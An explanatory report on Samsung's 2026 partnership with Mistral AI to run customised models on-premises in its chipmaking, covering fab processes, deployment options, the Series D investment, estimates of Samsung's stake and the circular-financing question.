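# Samsung's partnership with Mistral to use AI in its semiconductor operations

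## What are Samsung's chip division, Mistral and on-premises AI?

In September 2026 Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones, televisions and computer chips, partnered with Mistral AI, a French AI developer. Samsung (2026) announced that it would use Mistral's models across its semiconductor operations and run them on-premises, meaning on computers that Samsung controls.

### The Device Solutions division

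Samsung's semiconductor business is its Device Solutions (DS) division, which Young Hyun Jun heads. Samsung Electronics' *2025 Business Report* divides it into three businesses. The Memory Business makes DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor works on it, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. The System LSI Business designs logic chips, which carry out computations. Its main products are the central processors of mobile phones, and it also sells camera image sensors. The Foundry Business manufactures chips to other companies' designs.

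Samsung and Intel both design and manufacture chips, while Taiwan's TSMC only manufactures them, according to ZDNet's *Samsung's chip division wants the top spot back*. Chip companies can therefore be both rivals and customers of one another, and a foundry's computers hold its customers' designs as well as its own methods.

Memory brings in nearly all of the DS division's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the division earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion won (about 80 billion US dollars) in operating profit, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The profit came from demand for memory in AI data centres, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to AI processors and feed them data quickly. The division's revenue was 147.1 trillion won. Memory accounted for 140.7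 trillion of that, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, for iNews24, a Korean site. System LSI and the foundry still made losses, according to 고 (2026) in *삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림*. The foundry's results improved, partly because it sold more base dies, the chips at the bottom of HBM stacks, according to 박.

Given these proportions, a small improvement in memory production is worth more to Samsung than a large one in logic while chips are in short supply. The company expects demand from AI to exceed the industry's supply by a wide margin in 2027, and during such a shortage it can sell almost any additional memory chip that works.

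### From a design to a tested chip

Engineers first draw a chip's circuit with computer-aided design software. The pattern is so dense that they check it on a greatly enlarged copy. Samsung's *Eight Major Steps to Semiconductor Fabrication, Part 4* (2015) describes an engineer walking across a version 10 to 50 metres wide. An electron beam then copies the pattern onto a photomask, a plate of very pure quartz glass that works like a photographic negative.

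The rest happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, which changes when light strikes it. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask or reflects it off the mask to project a smaller copy of the pattern onto the coating. Developing the coating removes parts of it, and gases or liquids etch away the material exposed underneath. The fab may also fire ions (electrically charged atoms) into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab repeats the cycle for each layer and eventually adds metal wiring to connect the parts.

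At each step, a machine follows a process recipe, which is the group of settings, such as temperature, gas flow and time, that the fab's engineers have chosen. An advanced logic wafer may go through lithography alone 80 times or more, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an article for the Dutch lithography company ASML, says the whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months from design to production.

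Electrical tests then show which chips on the wafer work. The fab discards the bad ones, cuts the wafer apart, packages the good chips and tests them again at various voltages and temperatures. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 400 of a wafer's 500 chips work, the yield is 80 per cent. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* says the yield depends on the cleanliness of the room, the accuracy of the equipment and the conditions of each process.

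Chipmakers care about very small faults because their effects multiply over many steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step independently ruins one chip in a thousand, the share that survives is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. Halving the failure rate at every step raises the yield to about 61 per cent. Real faults are not independent, since one badly adjusted machine can spoil a whole batch, but the example shows the scale of the problem. Finding the cause also takes time, because when a fault first appears in the electrical tests, the step responsible may have happened weeks earlier, among thousands of others. Samsung collects the results of its final tests and passes them to the teams that run manufacturing and assembly.

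### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had known each other since they were students, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In *Creating a European AI unicorn*, a McKinsey interview, Mensch says he worked on language models at Google DeepMind for two and a half years, while Lample and Lacroix worked at Meta. École Polytechnique (2023), where Mensch and Lample studied, reported that the company raised 105 million dollars at its launch and another 385 million that December.

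Staley (2026) writes in *What is Mistral AI?* that Mistral is known mainly for its open-weight models (explained below). It also sells Studio, for building and running AI applications; Forge, for training customised models; and Vibe, an AI agent that carries out long tasks and has a version for programmers. It rents out computing capacity for training and running models as well. In its September 2026 announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral reported operations in 20 countries and more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML.

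Mistral calls what it offers these customers "sovereign", meaning that the customer keeps control of its data, the models, the computers that run them, and the finished systems in daily use. *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026) lists finance, manufacturing and energy as industries for which Mistral builds customised models on the customer's premises, because they need a high level of data security.

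### Language models and their weights

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code to predict how a passage continues. It calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. This loop produces answers to questions, program code and commands to other software.

The model's predictions depend on its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The main stage of training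 alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

All this work produces a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes several AI processors, because a standard Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

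Training a model is so expensive that a company outside the AI industry usually starts from one that someone else has trained. Such a model has learned mostly from public text, which does not include a chipmaker's secrets, such as its recipes, unreleased designs and test results. Engineers who want the model's help with these have to send them to the computers it runs on, either with a question or as data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

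### Three places to run a model

A company can use a model on its supplier's cloud (computers the supplier runs and the customer reaches over the internet), in a private area of a cloud, or on-premises.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can see the data | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | The supplier | The customer and, within the limits of the contract, the supplier | The supplier |
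| Private area of a cloud | The cloud company, or the customer on rented machines | The customer; the cloud company's access depends on the contract and on technical barriers | The cloud company, and sometimes the supplier |
| On-premises | The customer | The customer, and any outsider it admits | The customer |

On a supplier's cloud, employees type into a chat application, or the customer's own programs send requests through an interface known as an API. The supplier's computers must process each request, so the customer relies on the supplier's promises and security to keep its data secret. The supplier also decides which version of the model everyone uses. Bengio and colleagues count this as a strength, because a supplier can send a correction to all its users at once. But a factory that has built its procedures around one version may not want changes it did not ask for.

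A private area is a part of a cloud company's data centres that other customers cannot reach. The cloud company is often not the model's developer. Mistral AI's technical documentation page *Deployment*, for example, lists Microsoft's Azure AI, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI among the services that offer its models. In a managed service, the cloud company runs the model and the customer never receives a copy of the weights. Alternatively, the customer rents machines and installs a copy itself. Either arrangement can keep the data away from the model's developer, but the cloud company still owns the machines and can close the account, or a government may order it to.

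On-premises use removes that dependence, but the customer has to buy the processors, keep them running and install every update. Mistral's documentation covers set-ups from a single graphics card to clusters of four or more H100s for its larger models. Mistral recommends an open-source program called vLLM, which loads the weights and answers requests. According to Mistral AI's *vLLM*, the program normally downloads the weights from Hugging Face, an online library of models, but it can also read them from the customer's own storage. The model can then run on machines with no external network connection.

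The supplier can still refuse to renew a licence or stop providing fixes and support. But it cannot turn the model off remotely unless the software needs regular permission from an outside server.

### Why open weights help

An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under a licence. It is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Mistral publishes its open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

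Published weights remove most of the obstacles for a company that wants to work on-premises. Its engineers can download a model, test it on confidential material and fine-tune it on the company's own machines before they sign anything with the developer. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* gives this freedom to reuse, modify and adapt a model as the reason weights are central to debates about openness. The developer also cannot recall the weights, so a manufacturer that has come to rely on a model can keep using it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a danger, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful.

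Still, on-premises use requires only that the customer has a copy of the weights, which a developer can deliver privately. The weights then stay closed to everyone else, and the contract determines whether the customer may alter the model and how long it may keep it. Mistral's deployment page lists its commercial models as available only through cloud companies or Mistral's own computing service, and reserves local installation for the open-weight ones. But Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* invites large customers to ask for a version of Studio that they can host themselves, so what a company like Samsung may install on its own servers depends on what it negotiates.

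## What did Samsung and Mistral agree to do?

Samsung and Mistral agreed to build AI models for designing and making chips, and to run them on Samsung's own computers. Neither company has published the contract. Outsiders know its terms from a short English announcement by Samsung and from Korean press reports of the same day. These accounts differ on several points, including who will build the models.

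### From Hwaseong to the Élysée Palace

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, went to South Korea in April 2026 during French President Emmanuel Macron's state visit. On 2 April, Mensch met Young Hyun Jun, the head of Samsung's DS division, at the company's chip campus in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The next day he spoke with Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, at a lunch in the South Korean presidential office.

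Mensch and Jun discussed supply chains for AI chips and related technologies at the Hwaseong meeting, according to unnamed industry sources in The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector*. Mistral was expanding its computing infrastructure while memory was scarce. An industry official compared the visit to recent talks between Samsung and Lisa Su, who runs the American chip designer AMD. The newspaper reported nothing about Samsung using Mistral's models.

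On 22 July the Financial Times reported that Samsung was negotiating to invest about €1 billion in Mistral. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Mistral declined to comment (*Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*). Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in *Samsung in talks to back Mistral's Series D, say reports*, found one source with direct knowledge who confirmed the talks, but warned that the terms could still change. Neither Reuters nor Leprince-Ringuet reported a plan to use Mistral's models in chipmaking. That part of the deal seems to have become public only in September, although the companies may have discussed it much earlier.

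Samsung and Mistral signed an investment agreement at the Élysée Palace on 8 September, Financial News reported that night in *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (2026). South Korean President Lee Jae Myung was on a state visit to France on 8 and 9 September, according to the Élysée's *Visite d'État de Lee Jae Myung, Président de la République de Corée* (2026). Photographs that Han published show Mensch with Presidents Lee and Macron, Samsung's chairman and Lee Jong-myung, a Samsung executive vice president, after the exchange of documents. Samsung dated its announcement 9 September because it was already past midnight in Seoul.

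The captions mention only an investment agreement. Samsung announced the technical partnership at the same summit, but it has not said whether the partnership has its own contract.

Korean reporters linked the signing to the summit slightly differently. Han wrote that the companies timed it to coincide with the meeting. In iNews24's *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*, 박 (2026) used the Korean phrase *gyegiro*, which can mean "on the occasion of" or "prompted by". The Korea Times' *Lee's trip to France builds fresh momentum to deepen 140-yr-old relationship* (2026) listed the deal among the results of the trip. South Korea and France also signed 16 agreements before and during the visit, and two memorandums called for joint research by Korean and French companies on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Financial News' *South Korea and France Sign 16 Cooperation Documents During Summit*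 (2026) counted the Samsung deal separately, as an agreement between private companies.

Neither Samsung nor Mistral credited diplomacy for the deal in its announcement, and neither did the South Korean officials whom The Korea Times quoted. If the July reports were right, the investment talks began at least seven weeks before the summit. The state visits probably helped in a smaller way, by bringing the executives together in April and giving them a date for the signing.

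### What Samsung promised

In its English announcement, Samsung described some things as done, promised others, and expressed hopes about the rest. The verbs show which is which.

| Samsung's verb | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "has led" | Mistral's Series D funding round, in which Samsung took an equity stake | Done |
| "will integrate" | Mistral's services, including Mistral Large, across the chip business, to develop customised on-premises models | Promised, without a date |
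| "will ensure" | The security and flexibility to process sensitive data inside Samsung's own infrastructure | Promised, as a property of the finished systems |
| "is expected to" | Mistral's platform giving Samsung tools that change how it designs and makes chips | Expectation |
| "aims to" | Faster development, more precise manufacturing and steadier yields in advanced memory and logic chips | Goal |
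| "plans to" | A broader move to AI across the semiconductor business | Intention |

Samsung has promised to integrate Mistral's services by bringing existing Mistral products into its chip business and using them to develop models suited to its own work. The only product it names is Mistral Large, Mistral's flagship language model. Mistral's training product, Forge, seems suited to developing those models, but Samsung does not mention it. Samsung also does not explain what the new models must be able to do. It describes them as "optimized for intelligence-driven infrastructure", which is too vague to test.

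Samsung's more concrete promise is that the systems will process its most sensitive technology and operating data entirely within its own infrastructure. An auditor could check this by looking at where the models run and what data leaves the network.

Samsung names two uses in the factory, defect detection and equipment optimisation. Defect detection means finding faults in wafers or chips. Equipment optimisation means adjusting and maintaining the machines so that each performs its step well and consistently. Samsung presents both as ways to reach its goals but does not promise a particular result from either. It also gives no current figures for yield or development time, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring improvement.

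Samsung's goal of "yield stabilization" is modest as worded, because a fab can stabilise its yield by stopping large swings between batches without raising the average. Engineers usually want to raise the average too, especially on a new process whose yield starts low.

Samsung could keep these promises in very different ways. An on-premises model could be a customised assistant that answers engineers' questions about manuals and test reports, which would save them some time, or a system that recommends new settings for the machines in a fab, which could change how many of the chips work. The announcement does not show which of these Samsung plans, or how much of each.

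Mistral has said less about the technical work. In Samsung's announcement, Mensch says Mistral will support Samsung with its "expertise in electronics and semiconductors". In its announcement of the funding round, Mistral names Samsung as the lead investor but does not mention the chip partnership. It presents the backing of Samsung and ASML as evidence of growing confidence that its approach works in complex industrial settings.

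### What the Korean reports add

Four Korean outlets published longer accounts at 1 a.m. on 9 September in Seoul (6 p.m. on 8 September in Paris). These were Han's article, the iNews24 article, Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026), and 박's *삼성전자, 미스트랄 AI와 반도체 특화 AI 개발…설계·제조 혁신* (2026) for the Electronic Times. The identical timing and very similar wording suggest that all four reporters worked from the same Korean press release. The matching accounts are therefore good evidence of what the companies told the Korean press, but weak confirmation of the details.

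According to these reports, Samsung and Mistral will develop the AI jointly, combining the DS division's technical and manufacturing data with Mistral's methods for building models. According to the English announcement, however, Samsung will develop the AI using Mistral's products. The Korea Times instead reported that Mistral will develop an "exclusive AI model" for Samsung.

If Samsung's engineers customise the models themselves, Mistral is mainly a software supplier and its staff may never need to see a recipe or a test result. If the two companies develop the models jointly, Mistral's researchers would probably have to work with Samsung's engineers for months, perhaps inside Samsung's buildings and on its computers. Samsung would then have to decide which outsiders may see which data.

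"Exclusive" may also be misleading. The headline of 한 (2026), *한-프랑스 경제협력 가속화…삼성·佛미스트랄 "전용 AI 모델 개발"*, uses the Korean word *jeonyong*, which means reserved for one user. On that reading, only Samsung will use this model, but Mistral has not necessarily agreed not to build models for other chipmakers, and none of the reports mentions such a term.

The Korean reports say that, besides models, the companies plan to build an AI platform and an "operating system" suited to semiconductor work. The Korean term, *unyeong chegye*, refers here to the arrangements for running something from day to day, not a program like Windows. The reports do not list the parts, but a factory would normally need software that brings data from its machines to the model, controls which employees can use it, and records its answers. Without the machine data, the model would have no access to what is happening on the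 production line.

Samsung will introduce the technology in phases, for data analysis, defect prediction and process optimisation. These uses differ slightly from those in the English announcement. A program that detects defects may work from images in which the fault is already visible. Predicting a defect means estimating from earlier measurements whether a wafer is likely to fail, which is harder but gives engineers a chance to act sooner. Process optimisation is also broader than equipment optimisation, because it can include changes to recipes across several steps. Samsung may have worded the two versions loosely, so the difference does not prove that it has a second, more ambitious plan.

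The Korean reports are also more explicit about chip design. Han lists it as one of the areas where Samsung will apply the technology. The English announcement mentions design only in general terms, in describing what Mistral's tools are expected to do and in the remarks by Jun and Mensch. The two specific uses it names are both in the factory.

Samsung plans to extend the partnership later to its whole DS division, including memory, foundry and logic, and eventually to link customers and partners to an AI-based "ecosystem". Samsung's English wording implies that the integration covers its semiconductor operations from the start, but the Korean reports describe full coverage as a later step. Samsung therefore probably intends to start with a few teams or production lines, though none of the outlets identified them.

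They also did not explain what linking customers would involve. It might let a company designing a chip for Samsung's foundry use a Samsung model to check whether the fab can make the chip reliably. This would bring the customer's confidential designs into the system alongside Samsung's own data. Han also reports that the companies want to keep finding new uses for AI in the semiconductor industry and to take their collaboration to the global market, and Financial News mentions "joint business initiatives". Neither outlet describes a product or names a buyer.

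### Terms that the companies did not publish

The announcements and the Korean reports leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the size of the project:

- **The value of the technical work.** The €3 billion is the total that Mistral raised from all its investors, and no published figure shows what Samsung will pay for models, software or engineers.
- **The length of the contract.** The companies call the collaboration long-term, without giving a number of years or the conditions for ending it.
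- **A timetable.** The reports mention phases but give no date for a first trial or for use in production.
- **The fabs and products.** Samsung makes memory and logic chips at several sites, and a model customised for one production line may need more work before it is useful on another.
- **The model version.** Mistral has released several models under the name Mistral Large, with different licences.
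- **Ownership of the resulting models.** Neither company has said who will hold the rights to them.
- **A target for yield.** There is no target for defects or development time either.

Companies often leave such details out of announcements, and the contract itself may cover all of them. Some would also help competitors. Samsung is unlikely to want to publish the yield of a new memory process, for example, even to show that AI had improved it.

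The most important gap may be who owns the customised model. Such a model combines Mistral's original training with Samsung's data, so both companies could reasonably claim a share in it. The contract might give Samsung the finished weights outright, or only the right to use them for a certain period. It might also let Mistral reuse the methods it develops, but not the data, in work for another manufacturer. Running the model on Samsung's computers does not determine who owns it or what Mistral may reuse.

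The announcements also contain nothing about selling memory to Mistral, although that was reportedly the subject of the Hwaseong meeting. In the iNews24 article, 박 suggests that Samsung could later supply chips for Mistral's growing infrastructure while Mistral supplies AI for Samsung's factories, but the companies have not announced a supply contract.

### Progress since the signing

Samsung was already preparing to use more AI before it signed with Mistral. Its chairman called in 2026 for the company to use AI in all its work, from research to production and marketing, and in June the Samsung group announced a plan to do so across its affiliates. The DS division had also recently hired a specialist in deep learning and computer vision and another in data engineering, according to 박 in the same article. Nothing indicates that Samsung hired either for the work with Mistral.

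As of 9 September 2026, the date of the latest known information, Samsung and Mistral had signed the investment agreement and announced their plans for the models, but had not reported any in use. No news report found from October to early December 2026 describes a deployment, a joint team or a new statement about the partnership, though either company may have given details elsewhere, such as in a call with investors.

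## Why did Samsung also buy a stake in Mistral?

Samsung could have used Mistral's models without buying a stake. Airbus and HSBC use them, and neither is on the investor list Mistral published with its September funding round. Samsung briefly described its stake as a way "to support long-term technology collaboration". Korean reporters also see a commercial motive, because Mistral is building data centres, which need large amounts of memory.

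### The Series D round

Mistral raised €3 billion (about 4.7 trillion won) in its Series D, one of the lettered rounds in which start-ups sell new shares. Investors valued the company at more than €21 billion post-money, which includes the new cash, or about €18 billion before the investment.

Mistral calls this the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists rounds of €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025 after the two of 2023. Together the four raised €2.79 billion, less than the Series D alone. (Orrick gives the 2023 sums in euros, not in dollars as École Polytechnique did, and the lawyers are more likely to be right.)

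Samsung led the round with two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an investment firm that already owned shares in Mistral. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, which the other investors accept. The European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The Swedish investment company EQT manages the fund.

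The new investors included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the private equity firm Advent and funds managed by BlackRock. ASML and the American chip designer Nvidia, which already held shares, bought more. Microsoft did not take part, although it had agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, confirmed this to Reuters (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

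The €3 billion came from more than twenty investors, as 권 (2026) pointed out in *삼성, '유럽의 오픈AI'에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* on the day of the announcement. Some press reports, such as Han's (2026) *SamsungElectronics Leads 3 Billion Euro Investment in Mistral, 'Europe's AI Pride'*, describe the record sum as Samsung's own investment.

Samsung Venture Investment, the group's venture capital arm, had already joined Mistral's Series B round in 2024, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상*. Landauro and Howcroft wrote for Reuters that Samsung Electronics was investing in Mistral for the first time, which is correct only in the sense that the electronics company had not joined a round under its own name. In 2026 the DS division, which will use Mistral's models, led the investment. 장 takes this as a sign that the relationship has moved from an early financial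 investment to cooperation with the chip business.

### How large the stake could be

MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) noted that Samsung did not disclose how much it paid, and 박 reported that the size of its stake was also undisclosed. Samsung's third-quarter report, filed in Korea on 16 November, was its first regular financial report to cover September. The London notice of Samsung Electronics' *2026 3Q Interim Business Report* contains only a link to the report. No press report found by early December cites an amount for Mistral from the filing. If Samsung lists the holding separately, the amount should appear in the third-quarter report or in its annual report for 2026.

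The published figures put an upper limit on Samsung's stake. An investor's share after a funding round is the amount it paid divided by the post-money valuation, so the whole €3 billion bought at most 3 ÷ 21, or about 14.3 per cent, of Mistral. The round's actual share is slightly lower because the valuation was "more than" €21 billion, and Samsung's stake is smaller still because other investors contributed.

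The July press reports suggest a narrower range. 장 recalls that the sums mentioned then ranged from several hundred million euros to €1 billion. Neither company confirmed any of these figures, and Samsung may have changed its plans before September.

| If Samsung paid | It owns at most |
|---|---|
| €300 million | 1.4% |
| €500 million | 2.4% |
| €1 billion (the top of the July reports) | 4.8% |
| €3 billion (the whole round, so impossible) | 14.3% |

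There is no firm minimum, since an investor can lead a round without contributing any particular share of the money.

ASML led Mistral's Series C a year earlier, paying €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the company, according to 장. Its investment made up three-quarters of the €1.7 billion round. If Samsung had supplied the same proportion of the Series D, it would have paid about €2.3 billion and would also own about 11 per cent. The July reports suggest that Samsung invested much less.

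Samsung also paid a higher price than ASML. Mistral's valuation rose from €11.7 billion to €21 billion in a year, which Mealha's *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* describes as almost double. However, €3 billion of that increase is cash from the new round. Without it, the company's value rose 54 per cent, to about €18 billion. At ASML's price, €1 billion would have bought about 8.5 per cent of Mistral instead of 4.8 per cent.

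ASML bought shares in the Series D for an undisclosed sum. Had it not, the new shares issued in that round would have reduced its stake in Mistral from 11 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If Samsung paid €1 billion or less, ASML still owns at least about twice as much of Mistral as Samsung does.

### What Samsung may gain

A shareholding below 5 per cent does not let Samsung control Mistral. Small shareholders can still have influence if their contract gives them a seat on the board, regular financial information or a veto over certain decisions. Samsung did not announce any such rights, although investors of this size often negotiate some of them.

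A more practical benefit is that Samsung's investment helps Mistral stay in business and pay for research, which matters to a chip company that builds its procedures around one supplier. Running a model on its own servers protects Samsung from having the service switched off, but it does not guarantee that Mistral will keep producing better models. The investment may also give Samsung's engineers earlier access to new models and more say over what Mistral develops, though neither company has promised this, and Samsung could have asked for early access in an ordinary customer contract.

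Samsung may also make money from the stake. If it owns 4.8 per cent of Mistral, worth €1 billion, and Mistral's value doubles again without further dilution, the stake would be worth €2 billion. Samsung could not easily sell the shares now because Mistral is a private company. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that a stock market listing was an option but that Mistral was not in talks about one.

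권 suggests that Samsung could also use Mistral's models in its products and services. That would take the partnership well beyond the DS division, but the companies have not announced such a plan.

### What Mistral may gain

Mistral needs a lot of money for computing. It is spending €4 billion on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to Mealha. One is running outside Paris and another is under construction in Sweden. TNW reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks for the Paris site. Mensch wants the company to eventually rely entirely on computing capacity it builds itself.

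Mistral's sales cannot yet pay for this. Bergqvist said the company was on track to end 2026 with $1 billion (about €860 million) in annual recurring revenue, the income that a company's current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year. The Series D raised about three and a half times that amount.

Samsung is valuable to Mistral as a customer as well as an investor. Mistral wants manufacturers to trust its models with their most sensitive work. It already had ASML, which makes machines for chip factories and has tried Mistral's models in its own engineering, but Samsung runs the factories themselves. Mistral will have a strong argument to make to other manufacturers if Samsung's engineers find the models useful, but the investment alone will not persuade many buyers.

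### Would Mistral buy Samsung's memory?

장 names three products that Samsung could sell for Mistral's data centres: HBM, server DRAM and solid-state drives (SSDs). The ordinary processors that manage the work use server DRAM, while SSDs, which Samsung makes from NAND flash, store training data and finished weights. 권 thinks that Samsung's foundry and logic businesses could benefit too. Farooqui (2026) points out in *Samsung mulls major investment in AI startup Mistral at €20 billion valuation* that Mistral would also need a foundry if it ever designed its own AI chip.

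No report of a supply contract for any of these had appeared by early December 2026.

A direct contract for HBM would be unusual because Nvidia's AI processors come with the memory already attached. Nvidia buys the HBM, and data-centre owners pay for it as part of the processor's price. If Mistral fills its data centres with Nvidia chips, it may use Samsung's HBM without ordering any from Samsung. Server DRAM and SSDs are easier to buy separately, although server manufacturers often buy them and include them in complete machines.

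For Mistral, the main attraction may be getting memory at all during the shortage. Samsung's available HBM had already sold out by late October (고, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 107조 벌었다···세계 빅테크 새 역사(종합)*). In a shortage, the supplier decides whom to serve first, and a small buyer such as Mistral has little bargaining power compared with the largest cloud companies. Owning part of Mistral gives Samsung some reason to prioritize it, but Samsung would then have to give Mistral chips that another customer wanted, possibly one that buys far more.

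### Samsung's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Samsung has made agreements with several AI developers, including Mistral. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. According to the announcement, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Samsung and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership* (2025), Samsung agreed to act as a "strategic memory partner" for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data centres. OpenAI expected to need up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, and Samsung said it would help meet this demand.

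A letter of intent records what companies plan to do and usually does not oblige them to buy or sell a fixed amount. The 900,000 wafers were OpenAI's projected maximum, not an order. The announcement also said that Samsung SDS, the group's IT company, had become a reseller of OpenAI's services in Korea, and that Samsung was considering wider use of ChatGPT by its own employees. It did not mention Samsung buying shares in OpenAI.

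Samsung bought a stake in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in May 2026. SK hynix, its main Korean competitor in memory, invested in the same round, which valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars (Moon, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix invest in Anthropic as AI chip demand surges*). Samsung reportedly invested several trillion won, more than SK hynix or the American company Micron, the other two memory makers that took part. *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* (Financial News, 2026) attributes the figure to unnamed industry sources.

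Samsung therefore probably put more money into Anthropic than into Mistral, but for a much smaller share. Even 5 trillion won, less than 4 billion dollars, would have bought under 0.4 per cent of Anthropic. The highest figure for Mistral in the July reports was about 1.6 trillion won at September's exchange rate, which would have bought up to 4.8 per cent. Samsung is likely to be a much more important shareholder to Mistral than to Anthropic.

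Anthropic also named Samsung as a partner in its chip supply, mentioning logic chips as well as memory (서, 2026, *삼성전자, 앤스로픽 공급망 핵심 파트너 합류…파운드리 수주 기대감↑*). This raised hopes of work for Samsung's loss-making foundry. By August, Anthropic had confirmed that it was developing its own AI chip, but Samsung's role in making it was still only a hope (조, 2026, *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'*).

| AI developer | Samsung as investor | Samsung as chip supplier |
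|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No stake mentioned in the letter of intent | Letter of intent for memory, October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Stake bought in May 2026, reportedly for several trillion won | Named as a supply partner; no confirmed foundry order as of August 2026 |
| Mistral | Lead investor in September 2026, amount undisclosed | No confirmed contract |

Of the three agreements, the one with Mistral is the least tied to chip sales and the most tied to Samsung's own factories. This supports Samsung's explanation that it bought the stake to help the technical work, though it may also hope to sell chips later.

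### Is Samsung financing its own customers?

Critics of the AI boom object that chip companies are giving AI developers the money they use to buy chips, a practice often called circular financing. The objection could apply to Samsung's strategy, which 박 describes as a way to secure AI companies as future chip customers while using their technology.

Suppose that Samsung pays €100 million for new shares in Mistral, and Mistral spends the same €100 million on Samsung's memory. Samsung gets its cash back, reports €100 million of revenue, and records the shares as an asset instead of a cost. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares, but its sales figures look the same as if an independent customer had paid. If many chip companies did this on a large scale, investors could mistake the companies' own money for real demand and fund too many factories. If an AI developer failed, its supplier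 would also lose both the value of its shares and the developer's orders.

Nvidia's position in Mistral resembles this circular arrangement more closely than Samsung's does. Nvidia bought more Mistral shares in the Series D, and Mealha reports that the computing capacity Microsoft has agreed to fund is based on thousands of Nvidia chips. Samsung has a stake in Mistral but no confirmed sales to it.

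Samsung is also unlikely to have invested to increase its sales. Its memory revenue averaged about 1.5 trillion won a day in the third quarter of 2026. If Samsung paid €1 billion, or about 1.6 trillion won, and Mistral spent all of it on Samsung's memory, the purchases would equal about one day's sales. Even the full €3 billion from the round would buy only about three days' worth, and Mistral could not spend it all on memory because it also has to pay for processors, buildings and research.

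Samsung's total revenue that quarter was 195.3 trillion won (김, 2026, *삼성전자 분기 영업익 107조 시대…'75조' 주주환원 향방 1월 결정*), so €1 billion is about 0.8 per cent of it. The investment is also small compared with Samsung's spending on its own factories and equipment. Samsung spent 57 trillion won on these in the first nine months of 2026, with 93 per cent going to the chip business (이, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 시설투자 57조…93% 반도체에 집행*).

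Including Anthropic does not change the result much. If Samsung invested 5 trillion won in Anthropic and 1.6 trillion in Mistral, the total would be about 1.2 per cent of its annual memory revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The shortage is another reason to doubt the objection. Samsung does not need to pay anyone to take its memory while customers want more than it can make. Selling chips to Mistral would leave fewer for other customers, so Samsung's total sales would hardly change.

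This reply depends on the shortage, however. Memory prices have often fallen sharply after periods of heavy investment, and Samsung may be investing now to build relationships that will matter when chips are easier to get. The comparison also covers only Samsung's direct investments. Samsung's largest customers sell to AI developers that also depend on investors' money, so part of its memory revenue may depend on circular financing elsewhere in the industry. If AI spending fell, Samsung would lose memory sales and its AI shares would lose value, though the lost sales would hurt it far more.

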